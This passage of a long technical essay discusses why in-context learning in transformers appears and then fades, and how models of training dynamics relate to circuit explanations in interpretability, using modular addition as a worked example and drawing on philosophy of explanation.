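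Swapping layers between checkpoints supports the division of roles. The researchers put the second layer and the output weights from the end of training into every earlier checkpoint. After the initial plateau, the test scores were much the same as in the original run. So second-layer weights from a network that no longer learned in context could still do in-context learning with an earlier first layer. When the researchers instead combined the first layer and the embeddings from one checkpoint with the second layer from later ones, the network behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint.

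### How the final strategy helps the one it replaces

Competition can explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it forms first. The researchers trained the same network on data with randomly assigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. The loss plateaued, and the network acquired in-context learning far more slowly than on the original data, where other strategies were also available.

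The reason seems to be the shared second layer. When the researchers fixed the second layer and output weights at their final values from the original run, a new first layer learned in-context learning quickly. This alone doesn't show that the hybrid strategy helps, because those weights came from a network that had passed through an in-context stage. So they trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve and used its second layer instead. This worked when they took the second layer from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Earlier versions had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

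In-context learning therefore has a limited window in which to form. It appeared briefly if the researchers switched the hybrid-only run to the original data early enough, but never when they switched from late checkpoints. The final, hybrid strategy doesn't need in-context learning in order to form. It still formed in a further run where they disabled in-context learning by stopping the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, and a network with only one layer learned it just as well. In-context learning can, however, use a part that the hybrid strategy helps to build.

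### A minimal model of cooperation and competition

Singh and colleagues reproduce these dynamics with four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, that gradient descent adjusts towards the targets $a^*$, $b^*$, $c^*$ and $d^*$. The model extends the three-vector one from their clamping experiments. Its loss is

$$L = \Big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\Big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

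The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the hybrid strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, so progress on either strategy can help the other. The term with $\alpha$ penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which stand for the two uses of the first layer. The constant $\mu$ gives the hybrid strategy a small advantage in the long run. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, which makes $d$ slower to learn.

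Suppose that all the target vectors have length one, that $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, as in the simulation, and that $b$ and $c$ are already correct. The loss then depends on $a$ and $d$ as follows:

| Learned so far | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither $a$ nor $d$ | 1.1 |
| $a$ only (in-context learning) | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 |
| $d$ only (hybrid strategy) | 0 |

Learning $a$ removes most of the loss and cuts the initial gradient on $d$ to an eleventh of what it would otherwise be. But $d$ keeps growing slowly because of $\mu$, and as it grows, the penalty pushes $a$ back to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, learning $a$ removes all of the loss and nothing makes $d$ grow, so in-context learning lasts.

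In the simulation, the hybrid strategy also got briefly worse just as in-context learning formed. The researchers then found the same small setback in the real transformer's loss curves, where they hadn't noticed it before. However, the hybrid strategy's long-run advantage is an assumption of the simulated model, so the simulation doesn't explain it.

They looked for the source of this advantage in the data. The hybrid strategy matches an image to a label that never changes, but in-context learning has to match it to a different drawing of the same character. So they retrained the network with a context that included an exact copy of the image being classified. Both strategies could still solve the task, and in-context learning now lasted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer like the one from 2023. In-context learning showed no sign of declining there, although the comparison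 run hadn't completely lost it by then either. This result is better evidence for the model than its fit to already known curves, because the experiment was based on the model.

### Different learning speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain transience without any shared parts. Their network has one attention layer followed by ordinary hidden neurons. It sees $N$ items labelled +1 or −1 and has to label a further copy of one of them. In their simplified version, the hidden neurons memorise labels, the attention head copies them from the context, and the network adds up the two results. Two numbers describe the head: $\beta$ is how strongly it favours the matching item, and $w$ is how strongly it passes on that item's label. Early in training,

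$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the hidden neurons alone still assign to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. As the neurons memorise more, $c_1$ falls from one half towards zero and the head develops more slowly. If they memorise everything before the head develops, in-context learning never forms.

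This race implies a threshold in the number of different items. The neurons take time roughly proportional to the 0.7th power of the number of items, and the head takes time proportional to $N$. The threshold should therefore grow as $N^{1.43}$, and in the full transformer it grew as $N^{1.41}$. Near the threshold, models trained with different random seeds mostly either learned in context early or never did, as the theory implies.

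Once in-context learning has formed, little error remains, so memorisation slows down dramatically but doesn't stop. The head then fades only if regularisation acts on it. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $w$ alone, the loss becomes approximately

$$c_3e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

where $c_3$ starts near 1 and falls as the hidden neurons memorise. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the best value of $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1, but only 0.57 when $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001. The network no longer gains enough from the head to justify the penalty.

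Nguyen and Reddy's theory agrees with a 2023 finding that regularising only the attention layers doesn't preserve in-context learning, while regularising the hidden neurons helps preserve it. But in the same experiments, in-context learning also faded without any regularisation, which the theory can't explain. Nguyen and Reddy saw it fade only when they regularised the attention head more heavily than the hidden neurons.

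The two accounts also differ on what happens when memorisation is impossible. In the equations of Nguyen and Reddy, memorising can only slow the head down, so ruling it out should make in-context learning form sooner, but in the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues it made in-context learning form much later. Both accounts may be right about their own networks, because Nguyen and Reddy's has hidden neurons that can memorise separately, while Singh and colleagues' has only attention heads, which have to serve both strategies. Repeating the layer swaps and the training on random labels in a network with hidden neurons would show which account applies there.

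### Exposure to each class

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* compares the accuracy of the two strategies item by item. The in-weights prediction for an item improves each time the network sees that item. An in-context prediction has a minimum error, because some attention always leaks to wrong labels in the context. If there are two possible labels and one of eight labelled items in the context has the wrong label, the in-context loss can't fall below about 0.02 under the limit on attention that the paper uses as an example. If the labels contain no noise, the leading term of the bound on the in-weights loss falls below this after roughly 120 exposures. A network that always used the better predictor would rely on the context at first, then switch to memory, starting with common items.

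The account implies that a single network should still use the context for rare classes after it has stopped doing so for common ones. Experimenters could check this with a flip test for each class. The paper leaves open the case from 2023 in which both strategies can solve the task equally well. In its own experiments on such data, in-context learning sometimes lasted, and sometimes the two strategies coexisted.

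### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Another type of explanation doesn't depend on how attention works. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each output was a weighted sum of the input's entries plus noise, with the weights for each sequence taken from a fixed list of $M$ tasks. A network can solve this by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights and works on any task. It can also memorise the list and average over the tasks on it, favouring those that fit the examples. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

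Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising solution, those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and the rest finished somewhere between the two. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression and later towards the memorising solution, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose again.

Carroll and colleagues borrow their explanation from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ examples, a simple but less accurate solution remains the more probable one as long as

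$$\Delta\lambda\,\ln n > \Delta\ell\; n$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the extra loss of the simple solution and $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the accurate one. Since $n$ grows faster than its logarithm, the accurate solution eventually wins. If $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01 and $\Delta\lambda$ is 100, the change comes at about 117,000 examples. Halving the difference in loss delays it to about 248,000. A longer list of tasks brings the losses closer together and makes memorising more complex, and both effects delay the change.

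They measured complexity by the local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count, which they estimated from how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a solution. As the account requires, the complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression around where the detour began. But above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because those networks only partly implemented the memorising solution.

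This explanation has two larger gaps. The trade-off was derived for Bayesian inference, and nobody has derived it for gradient descent. The inequality also implies that ridge regression should always eventually be replaced, but networks trained on many tasks kept using it until training ended.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade-off into quantitative predictions. They treat the network's output as a weighted mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The logarithm of the ratio of their weights is

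$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where $N$ is now the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss and $\Delta K$ is a measure of its extra complexity. They estimate the complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. After they fitted three constants, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the outputs of regression transformers, without using the weights.

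The formula implies that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the networks behaved this way. Even with very many tasks, the networks' outputs drifted slowly towards memorising, so those that never left ridge regression may have needed more training. One of the tasks was to work out the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, which takes only counting, so transience doesn't require induction heads.

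The experiment with identical images doesn't distinguish these accounts from the four-vector model, because none of them gives a reason to expect in-context learning to fade if it no longer has the higher loss.

### Transience without circuits

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, find the same rise and fall in a method that can't form circuits at all. Kernel regression predicts an output from the similarity between the new input and the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity. It resembles a network in the lazy regime. On the same kind of regression task, it learns functions of increasing degree as the number of training examples grows:

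1. It first learns the average of the training tasks.
2. It then learns terms of degree three, which multiply an example's input, its output and the new input. These terms are nearly enough for ridge regression. They depend only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, which describe the tasks as a smooth Gaussian cloud.
3. It finally learns terms of higher degree, which depend on where the individual tasks lie within the cloud. These pull its predictions towards the memorised tasks.

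On this account, the general solution is an incomplete version of the memorising one, and the network doesn't switch between competing solutions. The theory needs no constants fitted to training curves. It matched experiments with up to 50,000 training sequences, and the researchers calculated the curve as far as $10^{12}$. Linear attention can't represent the memorising solution, so the exact results on attention heads in an earlier section couldn't have shown transience.

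Unlike kernel regression, transformers learn features, so Turnbull and Simon also tested the idea on them. They kept the number of training tasks the same but removed the higher-order statistics that distinguish the tasks from a Gaussian cloud. The transformers then took much longer to memorise. This counts against any account in which the number of tasks alone determines when they memorise. An account based on loss and complexity could still be right if the change also meant that memorising lowered the loss by less or required a more complex solution, which one could measure. Kernel regression has no layers to reuse, so its success doesn't refute the layer swaps, but it does show that a rise and fall in behaviour isn't enough evidence that one circuit has replaced another.

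### Does this happen in large language models?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented transient in-context learning in large language models. Language has a huge number of rare words and very uneven word frequencies, and both properties delayed the decline of in-context learning in their experiments. They warned that the decline might still appear as developers train small models on more and more text.

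In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, ten worked examples of a task and measured their accuracy on a new case. Accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, around step 1,000, and kept rising until training ended at step 143,000. So in-context learning didn't fade in these models, but they trained on only about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than many current models.

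However, some induction heads later became function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, researchers give the model examples with shuffled answers, replace a head's output with its average output on correct examples, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely. These heads appeared at about step 16,000 of training. Many had been induction heads earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

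By the end of training, induction heads and function-vector heads overlapped very little, and accuracy depended mostly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which depended more on induction heads except in the smaller models.

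Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may do several jobs at once, so that induction only appears to decline as their attention spreads out. This second explanation fits poorly with the finding that switching off function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never showed much induction. It also fits somewhat poorly with the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, whose models formed hardly any strong induction heads but still learned to answer from examples about as well as usual. If those models used function-vector heads, most of these heads can't have started as strong induction heads.

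Fine-tuning can make a language model stop using in-context learning in particular cases. The retrained model from the background section, a version of Gemini Nano 1, stopped copying the city from the prompt only for a name it had memorised. This is the item-by-item change the exposure account implies. But the researchers produced it deliberately with a small set of sentences, so it is weak evidence about whether ordinary pretraining would do the same.

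### Parts with a different past

An attention head's current role can be a poor guide to how it formed. In the two-layer network, the second-layer heads started as induction heads and ended up recalling learned associations, though their own weights changed little. In Pythia, individual heads switched from induction to representing tasks. These heads still matter, unlike the class-selective neurons in ResNet-50, which may be leftovers with no important role.

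The first layer of the finished two-layer network is harder to explain by what it does now. When the researchers removed its contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy on the hybrid test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (guessing would give 50%). Removing its contribution to the values was almost as damaging. Yet a one-layer network can carry out the same strategy, so the task doesn't require a second layer that depends on the first. That dependence makes sense if the second layer learned to read from the first while the network was still using induction, which requires that connection.

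But the shared heads may not owe their form to the in-context stage alone, because a second layer trained only on the hybrid task could also support in-context learning for a while. The run in which the researchers blocked in-context learning could help settle this. If its second layer depends just as heavily on the first, the dependence isn't left over from the abandoned strategy.

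## How the history of a network bears on a circuit account of it

Once training has stopped, a network's weights and input completely determine its output. Two networks with the same architecture and weights give the same output for the same input, however they were trained, so knowing their history can't improve a prediction made from the weights and input. A sceptic might conclude that a network's history is redundant.

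A network's output depends on its input and current weights, not on how training produced those weights, so an attention head that once did induction and now does something else isn't still "really" an induction head. But if that made the training history redundant, it would make circuits redundant too, because anyone can compute the output by multiplying the matrices without knowing that the network contains a circuit. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one enormous function, wouldn't explain its behaviour in specific contexts. Researchers look for circuits because they want to know more than the output for one input, such as what would happen if a head were missing.

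The weights also don't show why training produced them, or what it would have produced from another random start or with other data. They may not even determine how the same network would change with further training. The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, so it will update two networks with identical weights differently if their averages differ.

The final weights also contain little information about the training that produced them. If both weights in the two-weight network start at 0.01, the loss plateaus before dropping, whereas it drops immediately if both start at 2. Both runs end with the two weights at 1, so it is impossible to tell from the final weights which run produced them. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of the two weights, so that difference is the only information about the start that remains, and it is zero in both runs.

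### Stories about finished networks and about their past

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a network's final state can easily mistake a pleasing story for a useful analysis. She compares this to the old European belief that a bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of hospitality. The bird does feed the chick, but the cuckoo's evolution suggests that the bird is the victim of a parasite rather than a generous host.

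One of Saphra's examples concerns language models that represent two words more similarly if the words are closely linked in the grammar of a sentence. These models may be grouping words by grammar, or the similarity may only reflect how often pairs like "football match" occur together. Saphra thinks that training favours the grammatical explanation for some models, because they encode local information early and learn longer-distance relations more easily when these build on short, familiar phrases.

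This use of history is consistent with the sceptic's premise. Saphra uses the network's past as evidence to choose between two accounts of its present mechanism. In principle the finished weights contain the answer, but researchers can't yet read them well enough to find it.

She nearly made the mistake herself in a study of text classifiers that she and her co-authors had trained from many random seeds. The finished models fell into distinct groups that generalised differently. The team suspected that each group was stuck in its own region of the loss landscape, but one group might have been an earlier stage of the other. Checkpoints showed that the models most typical of each group settled further into it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better group.

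Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that a finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property. This position is more plausible than her slogan in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". For example, the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition can be understood without reference to how the network was trained.

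An account of a network's past can also be plausible but poorly supported. In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that image classifiers do better if experimenters prevent class-selective neurons from forming. Biderman and colleagues, citing earlier work, also describe these neurons as harmful. But in the experiments of Ranadive and colleagues, strongly penalizing selectivity from the start of training lowered final accuracy. The neurons may well be remnants of early training, but the evidence is more mixed than these accounts suggest.

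Biderman and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that a science of AI has to explain why a model developed a behaviour, not only why it gave a particular output. An account of training can apply to every model the process produces, whereas an account of one finished model applies to one set of weights. This is a good reason to want developmental explanations, but it doesn't make circuit accounts unscientific. Some circuits recur across many networks, and many theories of training hold only for small starting weights.

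### Separate inquiries that can help each other

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four properties of the explanations it seeks:

- Model-level: they concern the neural network itself, and not the software around it.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
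- Causal-mechanistic: they trace an unbroken chain of causes.
- Falsifiable: evidence could refute them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that each of its intermediate steps matches the network's activations at the corresponding layer.

"Model-level" excludes things like search tools and methods of sampling words, but it doesn't by itself exclude training. The definition's standard of faithfulness, however, does imply that developmental explanation is a separate inquiry, as it was for Tinbergen. A history of training doesn't contain the steps between an input and an output, so it has nothing to compare with the activations. For example, the formula for when a linear network learns each mode can't be faithful in this sense, even if it is accurate.

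Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to use it for. An engineer repairing a particular model may need to know its circuit, while one planning the next training run needs to know what produced that circuit.

Simon and colleagues compare circuit research to biology and the theory of training to physics, and they expect each to help the other. Circuit researchers find phenomena that need explaining, often on more structured data than theorists have used, and theorists can work out why those phenomena arise. Theorists can also check assumptions that circuit researchers tend to take for granted, for example that a circuit occupies a particular subset of a network's components.

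A linear network spreads each mode over all its neurons, so a search for the neuron responsible for one mode would fail. A similar search could succeed in a network that gains its units one at a time. Researchers can therefore use theory from small networks to judge where to expect localised circuits before looking for them.

### Modular addition, side by side

Modular addition is the best-developed example of this exchange. Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit in 2023, and theorists have since tried to derive it from training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network contains from the "forward" question of why training produces it. Gradient descent won't necessarily find waves just because they can be used for addition.

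Their answer starts from the training data. If the first number is 3, the examples pair every possible second number with the answer three places further round the circle. The matrix of these pairings shifts a list by three places, and each first number gives a different shift. All these shifts have the same eigenvectors, the waves, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. In a two-layer network with small starting weights, the main terms of the gradient depend on the data only through these shifts, so each wave in a neuron's weights grows almost independently of the others.

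For one neuron, let $\hat u_r$, $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$ be the amounts of wave $r$ in its weights for the first number, the second number and the output. Then

$$\frac{d\hat u_r}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w_r\,\overline{\hat v_r} - \lambda\,\hat u_r$$

and the other two obey similar equations. Here $C$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and the bar denotes the complex conjugate, which keeps track of the phases. If the phases match and all three amounts have the same size $a$, this becomes $da/dt = Ca^2 - \lambda a$. With $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a wave that starts at 0.02 grows, while one that starts at 0.008 shrinks to nothing. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold, and the wave with the best start outgrows the others in the same neuron.

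*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same competition but starts from the waves. It proves that, for quadratic neurons, a frequency wins if it starts out large and its phases are already well matched. The main experiments used 512 ReLU neurons and numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven possible frequencies. Neurons with the same frequency had evenly spread phases, which lets their errors cancel. Wang and colleagues object that this analysis presupposes that waves matter. The objection is fair, because a theory that starts from waves couldn't have given Nanda and colleagues a reason to look for them.

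The table compares what each type of account contributes.

| Question | Circuit account | Developmental account |
|---|---|---|
| How does the network add two numbers it hasn't seen together? | It treats them as angles, adds the angles and scores every possible answer | No answer, unless someone also works out what the final weights compute |
| Which frequencies does it need now? | Five in the main network of Nanda and colleagues | No answer without examining the finished network |
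| Why does it use waves? | Waves are sufficient for the task | The data consist of shifts, and waves are the eigenvectors of every shift |
| Why does a neuron have only one frequency? | Observed, not explained | The frequency with the best start outgrows the others |
| In what order do the waves appear? | No answer from the finished weights | Strongest in the input code first, or random if all are equally strong |
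| What would more weight decay do? | No answer without training another network | Fewer neurons would grow, and eventually none |

The two columns describe different networks, however. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam, on 30% of the pairs. The order by strength comes from Kunin and colleagues, who studied quadratic neurons with small starting weights and trained on every pair.

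Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 80% of the pairs, a tenth of which had random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, it got nearly everything right, including the memorised random labels. At 0.0005 it generalised and did not fit the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. This pattern fits a threshold, although other effects of weight decay could produce it.

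### Different histories, different circuits

Different histories can end in the same circuit. When all the waves are equally strong, the random start determines their order, but a wide enough network can still end up with all of them. Two networks like those of He and colleagues will assign different frequencies to their first neuron, yet both will cover all eleven frequencies. Their circuits are therefore different when described neuron by neuron but the same when described wave by wave.

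Anyone who gives a developmental explanation therefore has to specify what it explains. The data explain why both networks use waves, and the starting weights explain why a particular neuron has a particular frequency. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers who average over random seeds treat everything that varies between seeds as noise, often without saying so. That is reasonable for explaining the waves, but it discards what someone studying a particular neuron wants to know.

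Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, here called the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles.

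A clock face shows how this works. The pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 7 and 7 all add up to 2 o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 1, and the midpoint of the third is at 7, directly opposite. All three midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre, and this line identifies the answer. The pair 10 and 4 also adds up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on the line for every answer. A network can work around this by combining several circles with different spacings.

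The two algorithms produce different output scores. For frequency $k$, the Clock scores the answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, while the Pizza multiplies this by $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. The Pizza's score for the correct answer therefore depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. In a network without working attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores from each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

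Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to its normal level. Networks with weak attention tended to use the Pizza, and those with strong attention the Clock. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. The networks learned the same task, but their architectures differed, so they didn't share a training recipe. A theory of two-layer networks without attention can't explain why some used the Pizza and others the Clock.

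Researchers disagree about whether the algorithms are really different. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition, including the kinds that Zhong and colleagues presented as counterexamples, tend to produce outputs with a common geometric structure. On this view, the intermediate layers differ because of how the phases for the two inputs line up. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also looks for a common algorithm, but notes that earlier studies found far fewer frequencies in one-layer transformers than in simpler networks. If there is a common algorithm, the theory of training would have a more general result to explain, but the theory would still have to account for these differences in detail.

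### Is the explanation causal or mathematical?

The formula for deep linear networks gives the order of learning in terms of singular values. Whether this is a causal explanation depends on what counts as a cause. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed.

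Singular values seem to meet this standard. In the example of the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the network half learns the difference between animals and plants at time 2.15, and the difference between canary and salmon at 3.45. An experimenter could raise the singular value of the canary/salmon mode from 1 to 2 without changing the other modes. The canary's targets would become 1.5 for flying and −0.5 for swimming, and the salmon's would become −0.5 for flying and 1.5 for swimming. The network would then half learn the difference between canary and salmon at 1.90, before it half learned the difference between animals and plants.

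An experimenter can manipulate a singular value even though it only summarises the data. Changing the data in a way that changes one singular value also changes the order of learning, just as raising the temperature melts ice even though temperature summarises the motion of molecules.

Other philosophers would emphasise the mathematics. Marc Lange (2013) describes a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, whatever the physical causes of her actions. Similarly, one step in the derivation of the waves relies on the fact that all shifts of a list have the same eigenvectors, which no intervention could make false.

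Whether a network's weights grow fastest along the strongest modes depends on the update rule as well as the data. The simplified version of the Muon optimiser reverses the order for the same four items with the same singular values. So the explanation has a mathematical part, about which modes the data contain, and a causal part, about how the weights grow along them during training.

Another possibility is what Elliott Sober in 1983 called equilibrium explanation. His example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of it will tend to have more grandchildren, so the population returns to equal numbers. This explains the ratio without tracing any particular population's history.

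Some facts about finished networks have equilibrium explanations. The weights in the two-weight network end at 1 whether they both start at 0.01 or at 2, so we can explain why they end there without knowing the path they took. But an equilibrium explanation can't account for the order in which a larger network learns its modes, because that order is part of the path. It also isn't enough when many solutions fit the data. In the matrix-completion experiments of Jacot and colleagues, even the end point depended on the scale of the starting weights.

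### When a simple network explains a complicated one

Transformers aren't linear networks, so a result about linear networks explains a transformer only if something connects the two. Philosophers disagree about what the connection has to be. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a model in which particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to simple rules. Real fluids don't work this way, but at large scales the particles flow as fluids do. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains how real fluids flow because physicists can show that most of the details it leaves out make no difference.

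Critics reply that such a model still explains through its similarity to the real system. Mark Povich argued in 2018 that it explains because it shares the few features on which the system's behaviour depends. On his view, it isn't necessary to show why the other details are irrelevant.

To apply Povich's view to transformers, researchers would have to show that the features that produce stages in a linear network, such as weights that grow at a rate proportional to their size, also produce them in a transformer. To apply Batterman and Rice's view, they would have to show that attention, activation functions, noise and the optimiser don't affect the result. Nobody has shown either for a large language model, and the optimiser does affect the result, since Adam and Muon both weaken proportional growth.

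Word embeddings are a better case, because Karkada and colleagues checked separately how much each of their two simplifications of word2vec matters. On either view, the linear theory could explain much of what word2vec learns, because researchers know which features the two share and roughly how much the omitted details matter.

Zhong and colleagues did something similar for modular addition. They varied attention and found that it affects whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, so a theory without attention might still explain the circles. But only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs met a strict test for circular representations, and the share was lower in deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. A theory that derives waves from the data has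 to explain these exceptions or state the conditions under which it applies.

In some cases, a network's training is so far only known to resemble what a theory describes. Biderman and colleagues studied OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. It seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions look like the best lower-dimensional versions of its final ones. This closely resembles a linear network that learns its strongest modes first. But Biderman and colleagues say it is unclear which theory of simplicity explains the finding, or whether any could have predicted it. Changing the relative strength of the dimensions in the data, or the scale of the starting weights, would show whether the same mechanism is responsible.

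Simon and colleagues are optimistic because networks with different architectures and data often develop similar representations. They argue that if many systems behave alike, the explanation probably depends on what the systems have in common. This resembles Batterman and Rice's argument but is weaker, because similar behaviour only suggests that the differences between the systems are irrelevant. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent similarity also depends on how researchers measure it.

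### What a history has to predict

In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long. He predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should predict what a model will be like before they train it.

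A developmental explanation should predict what will form, when it will form or what will change it, and the prediction should be specific enough to fail. The theory of He and colleagues allows an unusually strict test. An experimenter could measure the size and phase of every frequency in each neuron's starting weights and predict which frequency the neuron will end up with. With eleven possible frequencies, guessing would be right about one time in eleven.

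Kunin and colleagues' theory predicts the effects of changing the data. Halving a wave's coefficient in the input code should make the minimum wait for that wave eight times as long, if the neurons are equally large when the wait begins. Swapping the coefficients of two waves should swap their places in the order. Predictions about a new task are even harder to get right, because nobody can adjust the theory to fit a circuit they have already seen. Wang and colleagues applied their method to XOR, another operation on pairs of inputs, and found the frequencies it predicted in their experiments.

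Biderman and colleagues note that a curve fitted to earlier training runs might predict a property correctly and still leave its cause unknown. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues for when induction heads form partly has this limitation, because it includes the effects of batch size and context length without deriving them from how the heads develop.

Zhong and colleagues propose a history that still needs this kind of test. Their Pizza network contained three additional circles that did well on exactly those opposite pairs that the main circles handled badly. But the network hardly used them. The main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, and the additional ones alone only 16.7%. They conjecture that the additional circles formed early in training to compensate for the main ones, and that weight decay later reduced the network's reliance on the additional circles.

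This is plausible, but the network may also never have relied on them. If the conjecture is right, removing the additional circles should do much more damage at early checkpoints than at the end of training, especially on opposite pairs. The network should also keep using the circles if the experimenter turns off weight decay after they have formed.
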